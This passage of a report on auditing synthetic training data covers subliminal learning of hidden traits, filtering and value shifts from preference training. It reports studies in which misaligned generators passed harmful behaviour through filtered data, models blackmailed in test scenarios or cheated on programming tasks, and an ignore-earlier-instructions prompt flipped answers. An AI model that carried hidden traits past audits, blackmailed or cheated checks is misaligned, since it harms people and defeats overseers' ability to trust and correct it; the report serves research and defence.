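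They compared two filters on a newer dataset, HelpSteer3. Keeping only pairs with a large difference in reward lowered average benchmark scores by 1.08 points for a Llama model and 0.67 for a Qwen model. Keeping every pair in which FsfairX agreed with the label raised the averages by 0.72 and 0.37 points, respectively. The differences are small, but they suggest that a pair with a small difference in reward can still be useful if its label is right.

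Filters can also change which tasks a dataset covers. Djuhera and colleagues built a new dataset from all five, keeping only clear prompts, answers with high rewards, and labels that FsfairX agreed with. Requests for information made up 28.5% of the result, compared with 48.6% of TuluDPO, the largest source (48.6% comes from a table in the paper, but the text gives 38%). The researchers then added 17,000 maths and coding pairs, and after that 3,000 requests for information and reasoning tasks whose prompts were only of average quality. Llama's overall score rose from 54.16 to 55.36 after the first addition and to 56.04 after the second, so relaxing the quality filter for underrepresented tasks seems to have helped.

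These experiments measured mostly knowledge, maths and coding. On contested questions, a label may be disputed because people disagree, and removing such labels would leave only the questions with a clear winner. The auditor should check separately how each filter treats contested pairs. A filter that judges only the visible content may also leave a generator's inherited traits in place. If a filter removes most of the pairs from some seeds, it can reduce the effective sample size by more than the number of pairs removed suggests.

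### When cleaner data does not train better models

In their survey of ways to evaluate model-generated data, Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue for measuring the data itself instead of relying on the performance of models trained on it. Ha Xuan and colleagues tested whether such measurements predict how useful the data is for training. They used two tasks, sorting news by topic and text by sentiment, in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, for eight combinations of task and language.

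For each combination, a Qwen model generated a pool of labelled examples and a larger Qwen model judged them. Five selection methods each chose 64 examples from the same pool. For each method, the researchers trained a small classifier on its 64 examples plus the same 64 examples from existing human-labelled datasets. They measured performance with macro-F1, which scores each category from 0 to 1 based on missed cases and false alarms, then averages the scores.

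| Selection method | Labels judged correct | Examples breaking an audit rule | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 64 generated | 76.7% | 48.6% | 0.167 |
| Highest judged quality (AlpaGasus-style) | 89.0% | 24.6% | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and variety (DEITA-style) | 86.9% | 29.9% | 0.128 |
| Audit rules, then random choice (CoSDA-EQ) | 83.6% | 10.9% | 0.133 |
| Audit rules, then ranking by audit scores (CoSDA-V2) | 90.4% | 16.2% | 0.163 |

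The audit rules covered overlap with test data, superficial clues to the label, and whether a small edit changed the label as intended. CoSDA-V2 had the most labels judged correct, but its classifiers did slightly worse than those trained on the first 64 examples. Within each combination of task and language, the rank correlation between label correctness and macro-F1 averaged only 0.04.

Ha Xuan and colleagues suggest that strict rules removed examples the classifier needed. On Amharic news, CoSDA-V2 scored 0.105, compared with 0.286 for the first 64 examples, and far fewer examples passed the editing test in Amharic than in the other languages. The AlpaGasus-style method made the least varied selection of the five, so greater variety does not explain its success.

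The result is too fragile to support a general rule. The researchers ran each comparison once, all the scores were very low, and chance could explain the average differences from the first 64 examples. In three of the eight combinations, most methods produced nearly identical scores because the classifier had barely learned the task. Leaving out those three raises the correlation between the methods' average label correctness and average macro-F1 from 0.10 to 0.50. The researchers emphasize that the AlpaGasus-style method's lead grew in the remaining five, but the higher correlation suggests the audit contained some information about usefulness. They did not test preference data and only conjecture that it could show the same mismatch.

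They recommend reporting audit scores and training results for the same selected examples. For the invented file, the developer could train one model on the 6,000 contested pairs that the filter kept and another on 6,000 drawn at random from the 8,571, so that both have the same amount of data.

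## Testing for traits inherited from the generator model

The checks so far detect problems visible in the file, such as a missing topic or a wrong label. But a model can inherit a trait from its generator through records that look ordinary, so an auditor could read all 60,000 pairs in the invented file and miss it.

Survey researchers have a related problem with interviewers, whose manner or apparent opinions can influence everyone they question. The design effect formula applies here too, with interviewers in place of seeds. If ten interviewers question 100 people each, and answers given to the same interviewer have a correlation of 0.02, the 1,000 interviews provide as much information as 336 independent ones. If one interviewer questioned all 1,000 people, the interviews would provide only as much information as 48 independent ones.

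The generator of the invented file resembles that single interviewer, but differs in three ways. A pollster with ten interviewers can measure their influence by comparing their results, but an auditor with a file from one generator has to bring in a second generator for comparison. An interviewer also changes the recorded answers, and therefore the poll's estimate, while an inherited trait can leave the 62% unchanged and appear only after training, possibly on a subject that the file never mentions. Finally, an interviewer's influence on a poll doesn't depend on who analyses it, whereas the same generated data can change one model and leave another unaffected.

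### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model could acquire a preference from data with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main experiment, which has five steps:

1. Researchers give a model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that tells it to love cats.
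2. They ask this generator to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as both generator and student. The student named the generator's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the generator had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Preferences also passed through generated code. When the generator was misaligned, its student gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

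Automated inspection did no better than reading. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues tried several ways of finding the trait in the data, including a model judge, and none worked. The effect depended on the model being trained. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

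### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for this dependence, which Madl (2026) restates in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. Suppose the generator and the student start with the same parameters, and acquiring the trait moved the generator's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how the outputs for a prompt change when the parameters change. The generator's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first small step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, averaged over the prompts. Multiplying this step by Δ shows whether the two point the same way:

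Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step moves the student toward the generator or at right angles to that direction, but never away. This holds whatever the prompts are about, but it is guaranteed only if the two models share a starting point. Otherwise, the difference in their outputs also includes everything else that separates them.

The argument covers only one small step, and as Madl points out, it does not show how much of a trait will transfer. A toy experiment suggests that much of a trait can. A small network with a few extra outputs that play no part in the task learns to recognise handwritten digits. A student with the same starting parameters trains only to match those extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it then recognises digits well above chance.

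Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, in a roughly constant direction. Researchers can imitate this shift by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations. Students trained on the number lists developed a similar shift. Within one model, the shift changes both its answers about cats and, through quirks of its parameters, the numbers it generates. These quirks differ between models, so training a different model on those numbers does not produce the same shift. The mechanism also helps predict which preferences transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested on a Qwen model, the steering vector never made the model state the preference, and the students did not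 acquire it either.

To test whether the transfer depends on model quirks, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the parameters that the generator and student shared. The noise strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. It should have weakened the transfer if the numbers carried meaningful associations, such as nine for a cat's nine lives.

### How fragile the effect is, and how far it reaches

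Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on whose size depends on its "rank". Nief and colleagues found that transfer was usually strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained with Qwen's default system prompt, named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. A developer who trains every parameter on varied prompts may therefore face less risk from this particular effect.

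Traits other than favourite animals can also transfer. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer 11,000 ordinary Alpaca prompts, and filtered out anything about counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time, up from 27.3%. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts scored 26.6%. In another experiment, the generator answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the generator's number lists, the student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's. That student learned from the generator's probabilities for many possible tokens, which an ordinary dataset does not include.

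One generator wrote both answers in every preference pair of the invented file, so preference optimization may partly cancel the habits they share, although SFT on the chosen answers would not. But selecting pairs can also introduce a trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) kept the pairs from an existing preference dataset that agreed best with a prompt describing a trait. Training on these pairs produced flattery or misaligned behaviour, even in models other than the one used for selection. A model judge or filter might therefore pass on a trait that the generator does not have.

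### Opinions that pass through puzzles and arithmetic

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether opinions transfer. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions so that some favoured one group's majority answers and others favoured those of an opposing group, with groups defined by party, education or religion. For party, the copies selected as generators gave the Democratic answer in either 70–77% or 22–26% of the answers that matched one party's majority.

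Each generator then answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets that do not ask for opinions. WinoGrande has short language puzzles with two options, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K has school maths problems, which the generators answered with worked solutions. Liu and colleagues trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo students on these answers and measured

preference gap = agreement with group 1 after training on the group 1 generator's answers − agreement with group 1 after training on the group 2 generator's answers

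Both students start as the same model, so its original opinions cancel out in the comparison. The average gap was positive for every task dataset, every student model and all three pairs of groups. It was also positive on opinion questions that the generators had not been trained on. It was smallest for the Qwen student and largest for opinions that divide religious groups.

A positive gap means that the two students differ in the expected direction, but it does not show that each adopted its generator's opinions. Some of the gap could come from a preference for options in certain positions. WinoGrande and MMLU answers are single digits or letters, so if opinion training made a generator favour early options, its student could learn to do the same. That would change the student's survey results if one group's answers tended to come first. Shuffling the options would test this explanation,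 which fits GSM8K poorly because those students learned from worked solutions.

### Why the two experiments differ on shared ancestry

The owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, but opinions did pass from Llama to Qwen and OLMo. One likely reason is that the training data differed. Filtering data down to numbers removes nearly everything that different models would interpret in the same way, leaving mostly one model's quirks. Worked solutions still contain choices of wording and explanation that any model can learn from.

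*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues, who had biased models write concise answers to open-ended prompts and then removed every explicit mention of the subject of the bias. The bias still passed between model families such as Gemma and GPT. None of the filters reliably removed it, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

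The measurements also differ in sensitivity. A student has to change a lot before it names owls in most of its answers. Liu and colleagues compared students of opposed generators and averaged over many questions, which can reveal a much smaller shift. A weak effect across families could therefore appear in their experiment but not in the owl test.

Madl found another way for students to inherit traits, which does not require shared starting parameters. When Madl removed a company's name from the training signal, students still learned from the probabilities that the generator gave to related tokens, and the probability they gave the name rose to 0.40 on average. Choosing a generator from another model family therefore reduces one risk, but the dataset still needs testing.

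### Why deleting examples may not remove a trait

If reading cannot find every trace of a trait, a developer might delete all the examples that seem related to it. In a 2026 post, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind investigated why filtering SFT data in this way often fails. It studied three traits of Gemini models:

- **Negative emotion:** expressing distress when a user repeatedly says that an answer is wrong.
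- **Date confusion:** doubting that the year is really 2026.
- **Blackmail:** threatening someone in a highly contrived test scenario.

The team took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show these traits. It then trained the same Gemini 3 Flash base model on different sets of answers to those prompts. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but largely disappeared with Olmo's original training answers or with answers from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Negative emotion fell with the new prompts, whichever model answered them.

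The team had started with seven hypotheses about why filtering fails:

| Hypothesis | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter | Still possible; the experiments do not separate this from the persona explanation below |
| Subliminal learning | Evidence against: Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters |
| Fine-tuning activates a Gemini persona learned in pretraining | Evidence against a simple version: the three traits responded differently |
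| The remaining data suggests an assistant persona that would also have the trait | Mild support: date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers |
| The data does not settle how to behave on the test prompts, so pretraining decides | Possible for negative emotion; unlikely for the other two, which depended on the answers |
| Certain prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, because new answers to the same prompts removed them; unresolved for negative emotion |
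| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the fine-tuning data | Evidence against for date confusion and blackmail, for the same reason; unresolved for negative emotion |

The team then changed only part of the data. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on those prompts removed date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, replacing Gemini's answers on 540 prompts that led to role-play removed blackmail, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. A plausible explanation is that after deletion, the model still relies on tendencies learned from the rest of Gemini's answers, whereas replacement gives it different behaviour to imitate.

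These results are preliminary, and model judges scored all three traits. Blackmail also changed under almost every replacement the team tried, so role-play is probably not its only source. Limited capability may be the only reason Olmo does not blackmail. Still, if the generator of the invented file tends to favor keeping inheritance tax, the developer should consider having another model or a person rewrite its answers on the subject before resorting to deletion.

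### Screening the whole file before training

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that many methods for studying or blocking subliminal learning require the auditor to know the trait in advance. Jürß and Liò developed a test that doesn't require this and takes little compute. They convert each answer into a vector, subtract the vector of an unbiased model's answer to the same prompt, and average the differences over the whole dataset. Averaging can reveal a pattern too faint to see in one answer. They then list the 20 terms closest to the average. For datasets biased toward Catholicism, these terms included "spirituality" and "dignity".

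When the comparison model was an unbiased copy of the generator, the list contained a word related to the true bias 97% of the time and a word related to a given wrong bias 7% of the time. With other comparison models, the figures were 57% and 11%. Using other models is more realistic, because a developer rarely has a version of its generator without the trait. Every test dataset had a single bias throughout, which makes the task easier than a real audit. The method also identifies subjects but not attitudes toward them, so answers for and against inheritance tax could produce the same list.

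Hu and colleagues instead search for the system prompt that best predicts the data. In 18 of 20 runs on number lists, the recovered prompt named the right animal. The search sometimes succeeded on data that had not changed the student, so a positive result is a reason to train and test a student before rejecting the file. The search might also miss a trait that no short prompt can describe. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, found no system prompt that matched their student's letter counting.

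### Training small students on contrasting data

The most direct test is to train a model on the data and look for a change. Adapting Liu and colleagues' design, the auditor could take 5,000 uncontested prompts from the invented file, such as requests for recipes or code, and have both the file's generator and an unrelated model answer them. The auditor would then train one copy of a small model on each set of answers and ask both copies the same contested questions. Because the training data contains no open argument, a consistent difference between the copies' positions would point to a hidden influence.

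The auditor can also instruct two copies of the file's generator to hold opposite views on inheritance tax. This version tests whether such data can transmit a view at all, but it doesn't show which view the generator has by default.

Either version needs several runs. Nief and colleagues found that regenerating the data changed the results much more than repeating the training did, so each run should use newly generated answers. Suppose three runs give differences of 8, 3 and 10 points. The average is 7, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about −2 to 16 points. Six runs with the same average and spread would narrow it to about 3 to 11 points.

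The test cannot detect a trait that both generators share. If both lean toward secular values, for instance, the students could show the same lean. A small student may also fail to show an effect that depends on the base model, so it should come from the same family as the model the developer plans to train, and ideally be that model. The training method and system prompt should also match the developer's.

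### Swapping the generator

A student experiment can reveal a difference without locating its source. To find the source, the auditor can follow the DeepMind team and keep the prompts fixed while replacing the answers for one group of prompts at a time. In the invented file, the auditor might have another generator rewrite the answers in the taxation pairs, train a student on the modified file, and then do the same for immigration. For each group, the auditor should also run the reverse swap, keeping that group's original answers and replacing all the others. If the trait disappears when the group's answers are replaced and appears when only they are kept, those answers are both necessary and sufficient for it.

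Swapping the generator changes everything about the answers at once, including their length and quality, and the new generator may have traits of its own. Using two or three replacement generators helps distinguish losing the old trait from gaining a new one. The test can also miss a trait that has several sources, each sufficient to produce it, because replacing one leaves the others in place. In a preference dataset, the judge has to label the new pairs, so the auditor should also check whether the share of balanced choices has changed.

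### Comparing activations before and after training

An auditor with access to a model's parameters can look for traces of fine-tuning in its activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 unrelated texts before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in activations over the first few tokens. They translated this change into related words, and they added an amplified version of it back to the model to see what text resulted. A GPT-5 agent given these clues identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even though it could ask ten times as many questions. The first agent also recognised a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

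The method is much less promising for a file like the invented one. The traces it looks for nearly vanished when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, and ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Even narrow training does not always leave readable traces. Students acquired the generator's preference whether it came from a steering vector or a system prompt, but Hadley and Gultepe found traces only with the steering vector. Finding no traces is therefore weak evidence that no trait transferred.

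### Asking about topics absent from the data

Every test that trains a student also needs questions to ask it. The invented file has no pairs about land reform or religion in schools, so a change in the student's answers on those subjects could not come from arguments about them in the file. Any fine-tuning can shift a model's answers somewhat, so the auditor should ask the same questions before training and also ask them of a student trained on another generator's data. A shift on a missing topic could still be ordinary generalization from arguments about related subjects. Repeating the test after training only on uncontested prompts helps distinguish such generalization from an inherited trait.

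A narrow questionnaire may miss what the student learned. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the generator's. An audit may also find a preference the student does not have. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that experiments using only generators that like something cannot show whether the student learned to like it or only to bring it up. For example, a student that mentions inheritance tax more often has not necessarily taken a side, so the auditor should ask for its position in several ways and vary the order of the options.

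Some traits also appear only under particular conditions, like the answers in French. The auditor should repeat the questions with the system prompt used in training, with the one planned for release and with none. The auditor should also vary the supposed user's name, language and stated opinions. No questionnaire can cover every trigger. When Madl trained student models that inherited a tendency to agree with users' false claims, all four audits tried on them missed the trait, in two model families.

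## Finding out which errors change the trained model's values

An error in a dataset affects a model's values only to the extent that the model learns it during training. The 12-point gap in the invented file could make the assistant much more reluctant to take a side than its users want, or it could have almost no effect. The effect depends on the size of the gap, how the chosen and rejected answers differ, the training method, and what the model had already learned.

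### Introducing one error at a time

The direct test is to introduce one error on purpose, in known doses, and see how the trained model changes. For one-sided labels in the invented file, it could work like this:

1. Make five versions of the file by flipping labels at random, so that the balanced answer wins 50%, 56%, 62%, 68% or 74% of the contested pairs. Everything else stays the same.
2. Train a copy of the same starting model on each version, using the method and settings the developer plans to use. Repeat with at least three random seeds.
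3. Ask every copy the same value questions, including some on topics the file lacks, and collect several answers to each.
4. Classify the answers and plot the model's share of balanced answers against the share in the labels.

The slope of the plot is the pass-through, the change in the model's answers for each point of error in the data. If the model's share of balanced answers rises by 3 points for every 6-point rise in the labels, the pass-through is 0.5, and the 12-point gap would shift the model's answers by about 6 points. The plot may be curved, so two doses are not enough.

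Random flips only roughly imitate a judge's mistakes. If the judge favours long answers, the auditor should flip the pairs in which the balanced answer is longest, because the model could then learn to prefer length instead of balance. The auditor can test coverage by replacing the pairs on one topic with pairs on others, and test a filter by training with and without it on the same number of pairs.

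Testing a single error at five doses, with three seeds per dose, takes 15 training runs. No published study seems to have compared coverage, sampling, measurement, nonresponse and processing errors in this way, so an auditor has to rely on experiments that each cover part of the question when deciding which error to test first.

### How early fine-tuning sets a model's positions

Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' positions throughout training. They began with pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on either 256,000 English examples from WildChat or 47,000 from Alpaca. At regular intervals, the model answered 550 questions from PRISM five times each. The questions covered 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic. Two of the researchers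 checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

On immigration, training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 points. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 1 point but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

These changes match the data. Among the examples most similar to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The comparison does not isolate the effect of one error, because the two datasets also differ in size, prompts and generator. But the models acquired a position on immigration even though neither dataset's creators set out to teach one.

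The "neutral" label also includes refusals, which made up 62% of a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat. The other 38% discussed several views. A model trained on these examples could score as neutral mostly because it had learned to refuse. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is balanced should therefore put refusals in their own category.

### The value gap

Preference training on standard datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues trained the fine-tuned models further on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, and concluded that the models' values barely changed. One exception was climate change, where training on UltraFeedback raised the probability of a supportive answer by 27 points with SimPO and 20 with PPO, but by only 1 with DPO.

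They attribute the generally small changes to a small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers in a pair express similar values. To measure the gap, they treat each answer's probabilities of supporting, being neutral and opposing as a point, and calculate the distance between the two points. For example, if the chosen answer has probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, and the rejected one 20%, 70% and 10%, the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, out of a maximum of about 1.41. In most pairs in both datasets, the gap was small and the answers differed mainly in style, so the labels contained little information about values.

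To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset with a wide gap. A large Qwen model answered 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a position and once opposing it. One version of the dataset always marked the supportive answer as chosen, and the other always marked it as rejected. The table shows how much the probability of the chosen position changed in the small Llama model that had been trained on WildChat.

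| Topic | Chosen position | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Climate action | Support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

DPO can clearly override positions learned in SFT when the value gap is wide. The differences between the methods are harder to interpret, because Bhatia and colleagues ran DPO with a learning rate 20 times as high as the one they used for PPO and SimPO, which could account for part of DPO's larger effect. They attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and SimPO's to a rule that weakens training once the chosen answer is far enough ahead of the rejected one.

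PPO did not always preserve values either. In a model first trained on Alpaca, PPO lowered support for climate action by 41 points when the chosen responses opposed it. That figure needs checking because the paper reports identical changes for a Llama and a Qwen model, which is probably a copying error.

The contested pairs in the invented file have a wide value gap by design, since one answer is balanced and the other takes a side. If the balanced answer's probabilities were 5%, 90% and 5%, and the one-sided answer's were 90%, 5% and 5%, the distance between them would be 1.20. Labelling errors in these pairs are therefore more likely to change the model's values than the same number of errors in UltraFeedback.

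### How a mixture of opinions becomes a preference

Liu, Xu and colleagues, whose work on opinions passing through puzzles and arithmetic used models from the same project, ran the closest published experiment to a test at known doses. For this experiment, they used survey questions on which the most common answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. They wrote 25 paraphrases of half the questions for training and kept the other half for testing only. They used eleven mixtures of training answers, with the share matching the first group ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

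They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT then both in either order. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to a question (eight here), a program scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more probable. The last stage used the mixture being tested, and any earlier stages used balanced data.

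The agreement score is the share of the model's answers that match the first group, excluding answers that match neither group. Amplification is how much farther this score is from 50% than the first group's share of the training answers is. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model gives the Democratic answer 85% of the time, the amplification is 15 points. The table averages the results over the three models and the three pairs of groups.

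| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

The models exaggerated the imbalance in 44 of 45 combinations of model, groups and path on covered questions, but in only two on the other questions. Where the score on those other questions was negative, the models still moved toward the group that supplied most of the training answers, but by less than the imbalance in the data, and they moved very little further once that group's share passed 70%. An imbalance on taxation could therefore have a large effect on answers about taxation and a smaller one on answers about land reform, which the file does not cover.

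Part of the amplification after SFT comes from how the researchers scored the models. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each answer the probability it has in the data. If 70% of the examples for a question give the Democratic answer, the ideal model gives that answer a probability of 70%. But the researchers counted only the most probable answer, so that model would score as Democratic every time.

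They repeated the analysis with full probabilities, and amplification shrank but did not disappear. But the second measure, which compares the model's distance from each group's real answers, has a similar problem. If one group splits 55–45 on a question and the other 45–55, a model that splits 70–30 gets the maximum score for agreeing with the first group, even if its training data also split 70–30. So the scores do not show that SFT makes a model's probabilities more lopsided than its data.

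Users may see lopsided answers anyway, because developers often set assistants to favour more probable words. At a temperature of 0.7, the setting Bhatia and colleagues used, a model's chance of giving a particular one-word answer would rise from 62% to about 67%.

DPO pushes probabilities apart by design. Suppose a share p of labels prefer answer A to answer B. The DPO loss is lowest when

(odds of A after training) / (odds of A before training) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

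where β sets how strongly the frozen copy of the starting model holds the trained one back. Both teams used a β of 0.1. If p is 50%, the right-hand side is 1 and the odds don't change. If p is 62%, it is (0.62/0.38)¹⁰, or about 134, so a model that began with even odds would end up preferring A 99% of the time. A 12-point error in the labels can thus turn no pressure at all into pressure toward near-certainty.

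Real training stops long before this point, and the formula assumes that the model cannot distinguish pairs labelled one way from pairs labelled the other, so the measured amplification was much smaller. But DPO did make models more confident. After training on a balanced mixture, their confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 was below 0.25 with SFT alone and about 0.7 when DPO followed.

When the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the mixture. They still acquired a preference, but mostly without exaggerating it.

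### Which later training can undo a preference

Liu, Xu and colleagues also tested whether further training could remove a preference. They used SFT to produce eleven versions of Llama, from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic, and then trained each one further on every mixture.

A second round of SFT on a mixture between 40% and 60% always brought the model back to even agreement, whatever its starting preference. DPO on a balanced mixture changed the models' preferences little. It brought a strongly partisan model back to even agreement only when the other party's answers were a clear majority of the data.

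Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were the least reliable. When GRPO came last, no mixture restored even agreement for four of the eleven Llama versions, five of the Qwen versions and eight of the OLMo versions. When DPO came last, the figures were three, seven and none. The path with the least amplification also best preserved an existing preference, so a method that seems safe for new errors can be poor at correcting errors the model has already learned.

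If the error is in the SFT data, the developer should correct that data and repeat SFT. Adding balanced preference pairs afterwards probably won't be enough, and deliberately one-sided pairs could overcorrect.

A repaired model can be less stable than it looks. Some models favoured Democratic answers after two training stages, but had reached that position in different ways. A prompt to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer changed 39% of the Democratic answers from models that had been neutral after the first stage, but only 14% from models that had been Democratic from the start. The auditor should therefore repeat the value questions with a prompt that pushes for the opposite answer.

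### Evidence from Gemini

The experiments so far used small models. Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2026 for two of its production models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Its interpretability team trained the pretrained version of each on Gemini's SFT data alone, then compared it with the released model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and other training.

The SFT-only and released models behaved very similarly in tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals, and cheating on a programming task, and on 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The team had not expected this and warns that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

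This is good evidence that SFT can matter most in a large commercial model, but it concerns safety behaviour, not positions on contested questions. The team notes that many of the behaviours its model graders flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms. If false alarms were equally common for both models, that part of the comparison would understate the difference between them.

### When narrow data spreads

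So far the data and the test questions have covered similar subjects, but training on one subject can change behaviour on others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated prompts after training on deliberately insecure code, and reports the same kind of spread in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. The 54,000 uncontested pairs in the invented file could therefore affect the trained model's values too.

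Rewarding good behaviour in a small part of the training data can also improve a model's behaviour more broadly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data for an OpenAI model with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model trained on the usual data with the same amount of compute, it did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, by 9.1 points on average.

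The researchers then changed the subjects of the conversations. A model trained only on health conversations did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0% on programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Another model, trained on every subject except health and science, improved on health tests about as much as the model trained on all subjects.

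The most useful comparison for an auditor kept the conversations the same and changed what the training rewarded. Seven of ten representative tests improved significantly when training rewarded beneficial traits, but none did with a generic reward for helpfulness and instruction following, so the choice of conversations alone evidently did not produce the gains. Some of the gains came with more caution, as refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Most of the gains remained when the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused.

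Training on narrow data does not always change a model's behaviour more broadly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced harmful behaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Training on better-reasoned answers to the same kind of dilemma lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these answers lowered it to about 1%. However, training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits.

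A much smaller dataset, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked better. Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced harmful behaviour on the test to about 1%, and the model also did best in the broader audit. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%. So two datasets can have the same prompts and recommend equally acceptable actions but differ greatly in how much they improve the model's behaviour, and counting correct labels would not reveal this difference.

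It is hard to guess from the names of values which ones will change together. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on one value at a time, for 49 values drawn from Anthropic's principles. They then measured the effect on 66 values using scenarios in which the model had to choose between two actions. If a is how often the base model acted on a value and a′ is how often the trained model did, the effect is

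(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and (a′ − a)/a otherwise.

For example, a rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining distance to 100%.

Similarity between written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would change the other (rank correlation 0.05). Similarity between the model's activations when it applied the two values was a much better predictor (0.45), but still left most of the variation unexplained. An auditor who suspects that a file overstates balance should therefore also test other values, such as honesty and deference.

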